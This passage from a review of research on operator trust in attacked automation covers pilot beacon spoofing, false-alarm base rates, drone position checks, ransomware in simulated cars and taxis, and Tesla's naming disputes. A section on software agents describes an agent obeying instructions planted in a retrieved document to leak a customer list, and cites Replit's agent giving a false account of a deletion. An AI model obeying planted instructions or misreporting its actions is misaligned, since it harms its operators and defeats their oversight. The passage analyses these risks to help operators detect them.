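Gontar and colleagues tested this in a flight simulator. They told 22 pilots that the study was about cockpit design and had them fly an approach to Munich by hand. The route required a left turn 3.8 nautical miles before a radio beacon. For the attack group, the needle pointing to the beacon swung round while the beacon was still eight nautical miles ahead. The needle normally does this when the aircraft passes over the beacon, so a pilot who believed it would conclude that the turn was overdue.

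Each pilot flew one test approach with a warning and one without, plus three flights meant as distractions. An air traffic controller gave the warning, saying the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack", and then banned further radio contact, so the pilot could not ask for details. In the other group nobody interfered with the beacon, so the same warning was a false alarm. The researchers excluded one ineligible pilot and lost some data from others to technical problems. They had usable decisions from 21 pilots and trust and workload ratings from 20.

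On approaches without a warning, trust in the aircraft's systems averaged 3.95 out of 7 in the attack group and 5.49 in the other group. The warning had no significant effect on trust. Workload and decisions varied as follows:

| Condition | Average workload (0 to 100) | Pilots who turned too early |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, no warning | 48.90 | 6 of 10 |
| Attack, correct warning | 41.65 | 3 of 10 |
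| No attack, false warning | 36.95 | 3 of 11 |
| No attack, no warning | 24.10 | 0 of 11 |

Overall, pilots got 9 of 20 approaches wrong under attack and 3 of 22 without one. Gontar and colleagues found this difference significant, but their test treated the approaches as independent even though each pilot flew two. Counting only the unwarned approaches avoids that problem and shows a wider gap, with 6 of 10 wrong under attack and 0 of 11 without one.

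Pilots made six wrong turns with the warning and six without it, so overall it did not improve their decisions. The warning may have helped when it was correct, with three fewer mistakes, and hurt when it was false, with three more, but neither change was statistically significant in so small a study. A correct warning also eased workload, though the evidence is thin because the result was significant only on a one-sided test. The increase in workload after a false warning was clearer.

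Eye-tracking suggests that an attack can be dangerous beyond the wrong turn itself, because pilots who were trying to work out what was wrong spent less time checking that the aircraft was flying safely. In the 25 seconds after the needle swung, unwarned pilots gave 35% of their measured attention to the basic flying instruments, such as speed and altitude, compared with 60% in undisturbed flight. A false warning alone lowered the figure to 39%.

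Gontar and colleagues report that the pilots did not consider a cyberattack when they tried to solve the problem. Most of those who went wrong without a warning thought they had flown past the beacon. They could have got the approach right without identifying an attack, by flying below the clouds to see where they were or by using other beacons. Either method would have worked just as well if the beacon had been broken. In the first minute, recognising that a reading is wrong may matter more than knowing the cause. The cause matters later, when someone has to decide whether other aircraft are at risk and whether a repair will be enough.

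The two groups also differed in age and experience, which complicates the comparison. Although the researchers assigned pilots at random, the attack group averaged 38 years of age and 6,063 flight hours, against 28 years and 951 hours in the other group. If the extra experience helped these pilots, the study understates the effect of the attack. But it might have hurt them, since Gontar and colleagues suspect that experience can mislead pilots when the readings are false. Experienced pilots may also rate an unfamiliar simulator lower, which would make the gap in trust look larger than it was.

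The other group encountered no fault of any kind, so a broken beacon might have lowered trust just as much. Separating the effect of an attack from that of an ordinary failure requires comparing the two, which some studies of passengers and drivers have tried to do.

### When the detector misses an attack

If pilots do not suspect an attack on their own, an automatic detector might alert them. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, gave such a detector, called a sentinel, to 32 air force officers who supervised a simulated unmanned ground vehicle through eight missions. The sentinel sometimes missed an attack and sometimes raised a false alarm.

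The researchers rated 95.3% of the officers' responses to false alarms as highly desirable. The officers did much worse when the system missed an attack. They became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. They relied too much on the system in 21.9% of these cases, and another 17.2% of responses were less desirable for other reasons. These percentages fit 14 and 11 responses out of 64, which would be two missions per officer, so a few people could have shifted them noticeably.

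The officers who relied too much may have taken the lack of an alert as evidence that all was well. This is partly reasonable, since it should be reassuring when a good detector gives no alert. But Gay and colleagues note that the armed forces normally train operators to trust their systems rather than suspect them, which could make operators more reassured by the lack of an alert than they should be. SERC lists learning to stay appropriately suspicious when no alert has come as one benefit of simulator training.

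Officers became more suspicious when an alarm coincided with an actual attack, but not in response to an alarm alone. In an earlier dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay concluded that an alert prompts operators to search more widely for information, and that what they find may then make them suspicious. Searching for more information is a sensible response to an alarm, and it may explain why the officers handled false alarms better than the pilots, three of whom turned too early after one. The pilots were flying by hand with a turn coming up and could not question the controller.

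Suspicion was also associated with slower and less desirable responses in the 2019 experiment. A confusing mission could have caused both, so the result does not show that suspicion made the officers perform badly. An officer who felt no suspicion during a missed attack might have done even worse.

AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that one pilot who tried such a monitoring system worried that an attack on the monitor itself could lead the pilot into a counterproductive decision. An operator who accepts this possibility cannot treat the monitor's result as final, whether or not it raises an alarm.

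### Why most alarms would be false

If attacks were rare, even a detector that nobody tampers with would usually be wrong when it sounded, just like the bridge drone's obstacle alarm. Suppose that someone attacks one drone mission in every 1,000. A detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other missions. Over 100,000 missions, this gives:

- 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95 and misses 5
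- 99,900 missions without an attack, of which 1,998 set off a false alarm

Of the detector's 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, or about 4.5%. An operator who hears an alarm should therefore consider an attack unlikely, though 45 times as likely as before. To make half of the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. Silence is strong evidence of no attack in this example, because only about one in 19,600 missions without an alarm involves an attack.

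The pilots' results suggest how much harm so many false alarms could do. In that study, a correct warning seemed to cut wrong turns from 60% to 30%, and a false one seemed to raise them from zero to 27%. If operators in this example reacted the same way, the detector would prevent about 29 mistakes over 100,000 missions and cause about 545. These figures are based on a handful of pilots and are not a forecast. The officers coped much better with false alarms, and a wrong turn during an attack might be far more serious than one when there is no attack. But half of the warnings in the pilots' experiment were false, which makes a detector look more useful than it would be where nearly all warnings are false.

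Operators might also learn to ignore the detector. Gontar and colleagues expect this cry-wolf effect, but their experiment could not show it because each pilot heard only one warning. The researchers recommend alarms that indicate how certain the threat is and which system it might affect. The pilots similarly said they would have liked to know which parts of the aircraft were affected and what the consequences might be.

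### Checking a drone's position by eye

A second check can make an alarm more informative if it does not depend on the same data. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) studied such a check for drones, in which people help detect false positions by working out where a drone really is. If the map puts the drone over a river and its camera shows a car park, the reported position is probably wrong. The researchers concluded from their experiment that this kind of teamwork between person and machine is viable. They identified two main operator strategies and found no significant difference in how often people using each one detected hacking correctly. Designers may therefore not need to make everyone search the same way.

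Suppose the operator in the earlier example checks the camera picture after every alarm, recognising 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirming 10% of the false alarms. The operator then confirms about 86 of the 95 real alarms and about 200 of the 1,998 false ones. About 30% of the confirmed alarms are real, compared with 4.5% of all alarms before the check. However, the operator also dismisses nine or ten real attacks that the detector had caught. The improvement also depends on the two checks failing for different reasons. If the detector uses the camera too, fog might impair both.

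The camera can show that a position is false, but not why. An update that converts coordinates wrongly could send the bridge drone to the same wrong steel as false position data would. If such bugs spoil five flights for every one that an attacker spoils, and both always produce the same mismatch, a bug is still five times as likely as an attack after the operator has seen the picture.

To tell an attack from a fault, the operator needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose a drone has gone astray, and so has a nearby drone from a different maker. This might happen in 80% of attacks with false position signals, but in only 2% of cases where the first drone has a software bug. The second stray drone is therefore 40 times as likely under an attack, which would change odds of five to one in favor of a bug into odds of eight to one in favor of an attack. A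 second stray drone of the same make would be much weaker evidence, because both might have the same faulty update.

The Jeep reports lacked evidence of this kind. Either a fault or a hacker could make a radio change station by itself. Owners could not inspect the software to find out which it was, and knowing that hacking was possible did not help them recognise it.

### When a software agent's output looks normal

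The pilots could at least see a needle move when it should not have. A software agent may follow planted instructions and still produce the report or code its operator expected. If nothing looks wrong, the operator never reaches the first step in Grazioli's model and has no reason to look for an explanation.

Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that agents differ from human colleagues in two ways. Anyone who can influence what an agent reads, such as a retrieved document, may be able to steer how it interprets its task. Agents also write almost as fluently without a sound basis as with one, whereas colleagues who are unsure often hesitate, admit ignorance or ask for help. An operator who has learned to notice a colleague's doubts may therefore expect signs of doubt that an agent doesn't give.

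A visible failure would not show operators whether the cause was an attack or a fault, either. If the code planted in Amazon Q had run, a user might have found files or cloud data missing, just as Crane did after a deletion that involved no attacker. Asking the agent what had happened would not be reliable, since Replit's agent gave a false answer.

An activity log that the agent does not write itself is the equivalent of the drone's camera. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told SC Media that security teams need "visibility not just into what agents say, but what they do". If an operator asks for a summary of a contract and the log shows the agent opening a customer database, something is wrong even if the summary is excellent. The operator may not be able to tell from the log whether the agent misunderstood the request or followed someone else's instructions.

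In one respect, though, software agents may be easier to investigate than drones. Planted instructions often have to exist somewhere as text or code, whereas a false radio signal can vanish without trace. AWS could inspect the tampered release, find what the intruder had added and work out why it had not run. An operator who keeps a copy of everything an agent reads may be able to do the same, if something prompts them to look.

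## Does an attack damage trust more than an ordinary failure?

An attack, such as planted instructions or false position data, can lower an operator's trust in two ways. The machine fails, as it would with a fault, and the operator also learns that somebody wanted it to fail. To measure the effect of learning this, an experiment has to keep the failure the same and change only the cause. With the bridge drone, every operator would receive the same close-ups of the wrong piece of steel. Half would then learn that an update had converted the coordinates wrongly, and half that someone had sent false position data.

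No published experiment on automated vehicles appears to compare an attack with the same failure arising from an ordinary fault. Researchers have staged several attacks on simulated cars and found that trust often falls, sometimes steeply. But they compared the attack with a faultless drive or with a different kind of failure. Gontar and colleagues similarly compared pilots under attack with pilots who met no fault.

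### A faultless drive after the attack

In *The Impact of Cybersecurity Attacks on Human Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Operations* (2025), Lim, Prendez and colleagues had 40 drivers complete three simulated drives. Trust fell after an attack and was still lower after a later drive in which nothing went wrong. In *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (2026), Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues describe the recovery as only partial.

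Trust has often returned faster after ordinary failures than it did after the attack in Lim and colleagues' study. In Lee and Moray's simulated dairy, one normal trial restored most of it, and in one study of automated driving it was rising again ten seconds after a failure ended. These comparisons don't establish that attacks damage trust for longer, because Lim and colleagues did not include an ordinary failure. An equally bad fault in the same simulator might have kept trust down for just as long.

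Some of the drivers also heard about a security fix, but this made no significant difference to their trust. If fear of another attack kept trust low, the news should have helped. The drivers may not have believed it, or may have assumed that the car had other weaknesses. Or they may have been wary simply because their last bad drive was recent. With only 40 drivers, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

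### A ransom message and a missing signal

In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) came closest to directly comparing an attack with a fault. They recruited 38 people, one of whom dropped out with simulator sickness. The simulated car could steer, brake and overtake by itself on a motorway while the driver did a word search on paper.

Each driver took three 12-minute trips, in varying order. On one, nothing went wrong. On another, the car overtook without its turn signals coming on, and gave no alert. On the remaining trip, a ransom message appeared on the central screen just as the car began to overtake. It addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect personal data the driver had typed in earlier. The car drove normally throughout, and the driver could clear the message by pressing a button marked "Pay after my trip".

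Scores on a questionnaire about trust in the situation did not differ significantly between the three trips. Nobody took over from the car on the faultless trip. Six drivers took over after the missing signals and nine after the ransom message, but that difference was not significant either. The clearest difference was in the word search, which 32 drivers resumed after the missing signals and 24 after the ransom message.

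Payre and colleagues treat resuming the puzzle as a sign of trust and conclude that the ransom message did more damage. The results do not support so strong a conclusion. A driver might put down a word search simply because a demand for money with their name on it is more interesting. Drivers who took over also reported less trust than those who did not, but they may have been less trusting to begin with, so this does not show that either failure lowered trust. A 2022 paper apparently based on the same experiment, *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, reports that trust fell after both failures, especially after the ransom message. The 2023 paper's comparison across all three trips gives that claim little support.

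Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two failures differed in visibility as well as cause. The ransom message filled a screen, but of the six drivers who took over after the missing turn signals, only one reported noticing they were missing. The message also threatened the driver's money and privacy, which the missing signals did not. A fairer comparison would have used a message of the same size, shown at the same moment, reporting an internal fault that had exposed the driver's data.

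Drivers disagreed about whether the ransom message was an attack. Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues (2022), in *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers’ Trust and Attitudes*, analysed their answers to an open question about whether they had noticed anything abnormal. Some wrote that they had been hacked, but others described spam or a glitch in the tablet. One wondered whether the hack affected the tablet or the driving system. Another did not tap the link, reasoning that hacking works only if you do. Some drivers in the attack condition therefore thought they were seeing an ordinary nuisance or malfunction. Others commented that the hacking did not feel real, which may have weakened its effect.

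Of the 33 drivers whose driving the software recorded after the ransom message, 24 never took over from the car. One driver took over and crashed about four seconds after the message appeared. That driver would have been safer leaving the car in control, because the attack had affected only the screen and the car was still driving normally, but none of the drivers could have known that.

### Passengers in a driverless taxi

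Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, tested attacks on people who could not take the wheel. Fifty passengers took three simulated taxi rides of about five miles through Coventry, in varying order. One ride was normal. On another, an attack changed the route, and the taxi did not announce the change. On the remaining ride, the tablet that passengers used to manage the trip froze, and a message demanded payment to resume the journey. After each ride, passengers answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average scores were:

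| Measure | Normal ride | Unannounced route change | Ransom message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Intention to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Both attacks significantly reduced trust compared with the normal ride, by 0.63 points after the route change and 0.80 after the ransom message. The difference between the two attacks was not significant. Alam and colleagues infer that after even a slight violation of trust, a more severe attack does little further damage in the short term. But a study of 50 people could easily miss a small difference. Passengers did feel significantly less safe after the ransom message than after the route change, and were less willing to use the service again.

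The study had no ride with an ordinary fault, although the route change may have come close. Passengers received no explanation for it and could have blamed roadworks or a navigation error. If most did, the experiment compared an apparent fault with an obvious attack, and found a small difference in trust and a clearer one in willingness to ride. This is speculative, because the questionnaires did not cover what passengers thought had happened. The ransom message also had a worse consequence than the detour, since it held up the journey until somebody paid.

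Alam and colleagues found a significant fall in trust after a ransom message and Payre and colleagues did not, perhaps because the attacks had different consequences. Payre's drivers could clear the screen or take the wheel, while Alam's passengers had lost the use of their tablet and depended on the taxi. If that explains the difference, what an attack does to people may matter more than the fact that it is an attack. The two studies also differed in size and in the people they recruited. Four-fifths of the taxi passengers had a master's degree or a doctorate, and most were under 31.

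### Would people never ride again?

The boldest claim about attacks and trust comes from publicity for a talk. In late 2025, UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* described research by Phillip Morgan, a psychologist at Cardiff University, and colleagues in the UK and Japan. According to the article, most participants would permanently give up riding in self-driving cars after a hack. Morgan was quoted as predicting only that "a lot of people" would refuse. The article cited a paper then under review and mentioned emerging evidence from Australia.

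The same researchers published a paper in March 2026, evidently the one under review. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues ran three online experiments, first with 163 people in the UK, then with 155 in the UK and 155 in Japan. Participants read a review of a fully self-driving car called Vehicle X, with star ratings for features such as comfort and safety. They then watched a simulator video from inside the car as it dealt with five buses. As the car overtook the last one, the dashboard began to flash, its displays moved erratically and a warning sounded. Participants then learned that a cyberattack was the cause.

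In the first experiment, average trust in Vehicle X fell from 79.7 out of 100 before the journey to 34.2 at the end. Trust in the company fell from 69.6 to 33.2. Trust in the car fell similarly in the later experiments, from 76.2 to 32.2 in the UK and from 65.8 to 35.7 in Japan. *The Effects of Cyber Readiness and Response on Human Trust* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and Morgan, 2023), an earlier study of 54 people, also found a steep decline.

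These are large drops, but the same experiments give little support to the claim that most people would give up self-driving cars. In the first experiment, willingness to use any self-driving car fell from 49.8 to 42.6, about a sixth of the fall in trust in Vehicle X. Trust in self-driving cars in general rose slightly, from 36.6 to 41.1. Answers varied widely, so many individuals might still refuse to ride, but the paper neither reports nor shows that a majority would. The claim may rest on the Australian evidence or on answers that the researchers did not publish.

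The fall in trust in Vehicle X also looks more dramatic because it began from a high score. Before reading the review, participants gave self-driving cars in general a trust score of only 36.6. The review raised the score for Vehicle X to almost 80, and the attack brought it back to about that first level. Participants seem to have lost the confidence in Vehicle X that a good review had given them, without becoming much more hostile to the technology.

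A fall of 45 points may not be unique to attacks. Three days of ordinary failure lowered trust in the imaginary cat feeder by the equivalent of 44 points, and one failed delivery lowered trust in the construction robot by about 20. The attack on Vehicle X lowered trust by more than twice as much as the failed delivery, but a passenger in a car at 30 miles an hour has more at stake than someone waiting for building materials. Half of the participants in the Vehicle X study had also just read that the company had handled the attack badly, which lowered their scores.

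Some of the immediate drop in trust may have come from the overtaking manoeuvre rather than the attack. Participants reported less trust whenever the car overtook a bus, even when nothing went wrong, than when it waited behind one. The attack happened during an overtake, whereas the car had waited behind the previous bus, so comparing trust at those two points exaggerates the attack's effect. But trust was lower after the attack than after either faultless overtake, so the manoeuvre cannot explain the whole drop.

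### The missing comparison

Before participants rated their trust, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues told all of them that a cyberattack had caused the flashing dashboard and warning sound in the video. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the failure from the effect of its cause. A loose connection could just as easily produce the same symptoms, so changing one sentence after the video would have allowed the researchers to tell half of the participants that the cause was faulty wiring. Any difference in trust between the two groups would then have shown whether an attack damages trust more than an ordinary failure.

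The word "cyberattack" would still need explaining, because participants who do not know what one involves may react only to the flashing lights. In the first experiment, participants rated ten features of a self-driving car, and "cyber" came last, below design. Some said they had not understood the term until the attack happened. The later experiments defined each feature, and "cyber" rose to fifth place in both countries.

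The effect might also be too small for a typical simulator study to detect. Suppose knowing there was an attacker lowered trust by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, the same as the difference in trust between the two attacks on the taxi. Trust scores in that study had a standard deviation of about 0.6. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment with a separate group for each cause would need 16 × (0.6/0.17)², or about 200 people in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing both versions to the same people would require fewer participants, but anyone who had just learned of an attack might suspect another when the next fault appeared.

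Studies with related designs also don't compare attacks with faults. Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, exposed drivers to three kinds of simulated attack, but compared drivers with different training. Zhang (2021) compared apologies in which a robot took the blame for a failure with apologies that blamed something outside it. This varies the explanation, as the missing experiment would, but it tests a way of repairing trust, and an outside cause need not involve malice.

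### Does an outside culprit excuse the machine?

Without a direct test, there are reasonable arguments that an attack would damage trust less than a fault, and that it would damage trust more. It might do less damage because the machine's ordinary performance may be unaffected. If someone sends false position data to the bridge drone, its camera and motors still work as well as before, and the operator has somebody else to blame. An attacker is clearly blameworthy, and Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to blame humans than automated systems, even when both shared responsibility.

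An attack may damage trust more than an ordinary failure because an operator might hold the attacker entirely responsible and still conclude that the drone is easy to turn against its owner. Unlike a motor fault, an attack also raises the possibility that the next failure will happen on the flight where it would do the most harm. It may also make the operator doubt earlier inspections that seemed to go well.

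A calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose an operator's trust in the bridge drone rests on nine good flights out of ten, and then a flight fails. If the cause was an ordinary fault that nobody has fixed, the record becomes 9 out of 11, and trust should fall from 90% to about 82%. If the cause was an attack, the failed flight reveals nothing about how well the drone works when left alone, so the operator can still expect 90% success on undisturbed flights. But the operator must now allow for further attacks. If attackers will spoil a share q of future flights, the expected success rate is:

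90% × (1 − q)

If q is 2%, the result is about 88%, and the attack should reduce trust less than the fault does. If q is 20%, the result is 72%, and the attack should reduce trust more. The two should reduce trust equally when q is one in eleven, or about 9%. A sensible operator would therefore lose much less trust after a prank that nobody is likely to repeat than after the first attack in a campaign. The formula leaves out the harm that each failure does, which could make even a small q matter a great deal.

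The same reasoning could explain why trust stayed low in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. If attackers disrupt one drive in eleven, the other ten still go smoothly, so a single faultless drive is little evidence that the danger has passed. But a working fix should lower q, and news of a fix did not significantly raise the drivers' trust. Either the drivers doubted the fix, or they were not reasoning this way.

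Participants' answers about blame suggest that an outside attacker is at most a partial excuse for the company. In the first experiment on Vehicle X, different groups' average agreement that the company was "most to blame" for the attack ranged from 52 to 77 out of 100. A large majority of the groups also agreed strongly that the company could have been better prepared. One participant wrote that the lack of security had changed their opinion of the company "from ‘competent’ to ‘negligent’ immediately". But none of the statements about blame mentioned the attackers, so participants could not say that the attackers deserved more of it.

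People may also judge a company more harshly if they knew beforehand that its security was weak. In the later experiments, some participants had read that Vehicle X had a very low security rating. Their average trust in the car ended at 20.1 in the UK and 37.3 in Japan. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people in the UK may place more weight on managing risks in advance, while people in Japan may be more tolerant of an organisation's shortcomings. This explanation is tentative because the experiments did not measure either attitude. The difference does suggest that people can disagree about whether an attack is outside interference or the result of negligence.

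An attack and a fault could also lower overall trust by the same amount but damage different parts of it. The fault might hurt trust in the machine's performance, while the attack might hurt trust in its purpose. There was a hint of this split in Roesler's experiment with the robot arm. The taxi passengers' answers would fit it too, since the ransom message damaged their confidence in privacy significantly more than the route change did, but did not damage their trust significantly more. However, a message about a ransom would be expected to make people worry about their data. An experiment that varied only the cause would need to measure trust in performance and trust in purpose separately, or it might miss the main difference.

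With software agents, it is less clear that an attacker counts as an outside cause. In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people read about a user and an AI system that both contributed to the hacking of a bank account, and judged how likely the loss would have been without each of them.

In the bridge drone case, the attacker's role is fairly easy to separate from the machine's, because the false data came from outside and the drone handled it as its makers intended. But suppose an agent reads a supplier's document, finds a planted instruction in it and sends the operator's customer list to a stranger. The loss happened only because an attacker planted the instruction and the agent obeyed it instead of just reading it. An operator could fairly describe the event as an attack or as a defect in the agent, and either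 way would have reason to trust the agent less with documents from strangers.

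## Do names, instructions and training teach people a machine's limits?

An operator who knew that an agent might obey instructions planted in a supplier's document could deny it access to the customer list. People can learn about such limits before they use a machine, from its name, written instructions or training. Nearly every owner knows the product's name, but not everyone opens the manual, and few private owners get any training.

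### What drivers infer from a name

In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) reports a telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers. Each answered questions about two Level 2 systems chosen at random from five: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name that Audi and Acura both used. Interviewers named each system without giving its brand or describing it, and asked which behaviours would be safe while it was on.

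The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, ran the survey in 2018. According to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. Six per cent thought it would be fine to nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other names. About 800 people answered for each name, so a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

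All five systems required an attentive driver. Super Cruise was the only one that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it used a camera to track their gaze instead. The system that drivers were most likely to associate with hands-free driving was therefore not built for it.

The survey cannot fully separate the effect of the name from that of its reputation. By 2018 many drivers had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, and some may have been recalling news stories or videos instead of interpreting the name. People who hear only a name also have to guess what the system does, whereas an owner has a manual and some experience.

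Regular users can still badly misjudge a system's limits. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems and asked whether they felt comfortable letting the system drive without having to watch the road. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they did, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

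If the name were the main influence, Autopilot owners should have been the most likely to treat their cars as self-driving. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that design and advertising also mattered. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The groups of owners also differed in age and sex. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and men were the majority in both groups but not among ProPILOT owners. In the journal version, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) warn that habits and attitudes in one group of owners may not generalise to another. Someone who wants to text on the motorway may also choose a car that seems to allow it, in which case they held the belief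 before they owned the car.

### Tesla changes its names

Regulators objected to the name "Autopilot" before either survey. DW's *Germany to Tesla* (2016) reported that the German transport regulator had asked Tesla to drop the word from its advertising. In July 2020 a German court banned phrases such as "autopilot inclusive", according to DW's *German court bans Tesla self-driving car adverts* (2020). An appeals court later let Tesla keep using the word in Germany, according to CleanTechnica's *German Court Overrules “Tesla Autopilot” Marketing Ban* (2022).

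The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) sets out its objections to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to Tesla's marketing claim that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to act on the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

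Tesla had by then changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD Supervised. In January 2026 it stopped selling Autopilot separately in the US and Canada, according to Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric vehicles. The next month, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Electrek noted that dropping Autopilot also steered owners towards FSD, which had just become a $99-a-month subscription, so the DMV's threat may not have been Tesla's only reason.

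Tesla also sued in February 2026 to get both names back. *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026) quotes the company's main defence, that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear, repeated statements that they did not make the car autonomous. Tesla had earlier disputed whether the DMV could punish it, arguing that the DMV had known about the names for years without acting and that the case violated the company's right to free speech (Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023)). Only the main defence is about what drivers understood, and it depends on the assumption that a clear statement of a limit corrects a misleading impression.

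A federal appeals court ruled that buyers with a similar complaint could no longer sue as a class because nothing proved that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The ruling leaves open whether the statement misled any of them.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised in April 2026 after more than a year and a half of testing. In explaining the approval, RDW stresses that a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. Yet the approved product had "self-driving" in its name, so Dutch buyers would see contradictory descriptions of it.

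In a statement of 6 October 2026, Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the system does not take over the whole driving task (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026). Tesla had offered the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" during talks in September, and its European websites were using it within days of the statement. The US site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" (Claims Journal, *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*, 2026). By then the system was available in eight European countries (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December 2026, according to *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group.

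The new name resembles "ProPilot Assist" and "Traffic Jam Assist", which fewer drivers in the 2018 survey linked with letting go of the wheel. But little else on Tesla's German page changed. Lambert found that Tesla still promised to drive people "almost anywhere" under supervision, advertised the system as seven times safer than human drivers, and ended the page with a section headed "The future is autonomous".

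Comparing Tesla drivers in Europe and America may not show what the new name does, because a difference in their behaviour could come from the software. RDW says that the European and American versions are not comparable.

### Stating a limit is not enough

A field experiment comes close to testing Tesla's defence, although with another company's car. Singer and Jenness recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system and briefly trained them before they drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised its capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to the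 same system, and both versions were accurate and included all important safety information. The US Department of Transportation's *A field test of how marketing and branding emphasis changes usage* reports that drivers received the material as a printed quick-start guide, a video or in-person training.

The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that the system could respond to hazards such as a construction worker standing in the road, even though all the materials had stated that it could not. During a highway drive of about 31 miles, this group also spent more time with their hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals.

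The route included a stretch of road known to cause trouble for such systems, so the system failed unexpectedly for every driver. Drivers in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system handed back control, enough time for a car to travel 440 feet at 60 miles an hour.

These results suggest that accurate statements are not enough to correct a misleading impression. They don't show how much the name contributed, because the researchers changed the name and the emphasis together. A manufacturer that switched to the name "DriveAssist" but kept the rest of the AutonoDrive material might gain very little.

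Written instructions can still help people who read them. In a 2019 driving-simulator study of 24 people, Forster and colleagues found that those who studied an owner's manual or an interactive tutorial understood and operated the automation better than those who received only general information. But the experiment ensured that they studied the material. When Tesla recalled its cars in December 2023, it added alerts and controls through a software update, with a written summary that owners could choose to read. Kahn and colleagues report that Tesla included no training, and that users' videos suggest the instructions were easy to ignore.

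### When explaining errors raises trust too far

Instructions can also explain why a machine makes mistakes. This should help an operator predict them, but it can also make the machine seem more dependable than it is. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had been told why it might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

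An explanation can do harm or good. Suppose a person working alone is right on 80% of pictures, and the aid is right on 60%. If the person follows the aid on a random fifth of the pictures, they get 76% right overall. If an explanation reassures them enough to follow the aid on a random half, they get only 70% right.

Now suppose the explanation is that shadows fool the aid, and that it fails on every picture with heavy shadows (40% of them) and on no others. A person who can spot those pictures can follow the aid on the rest:

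0.60 × 100% + 0.40 × 80% = 92%

The same true explanation can therefore help an operator who can use it to recognise when the machine is likely to fail, and mislead one who can't. Being told that a drone steers by camera helps an operator who can see fog at the bridge, but if the bridge is a kilometre away and out of sight, the explanation may only make past failures seem forgivable.

Dzindolet and colleagues' result is also a reason not to judge instructions by trust alone. A company that tests two manuals and keeps the one that leaves users more trusting may keep the wrong one. A better test would show users a mix of cases and count how often they rely on the machine when it is right and step in when it is wrong.

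### Model cards and system cards

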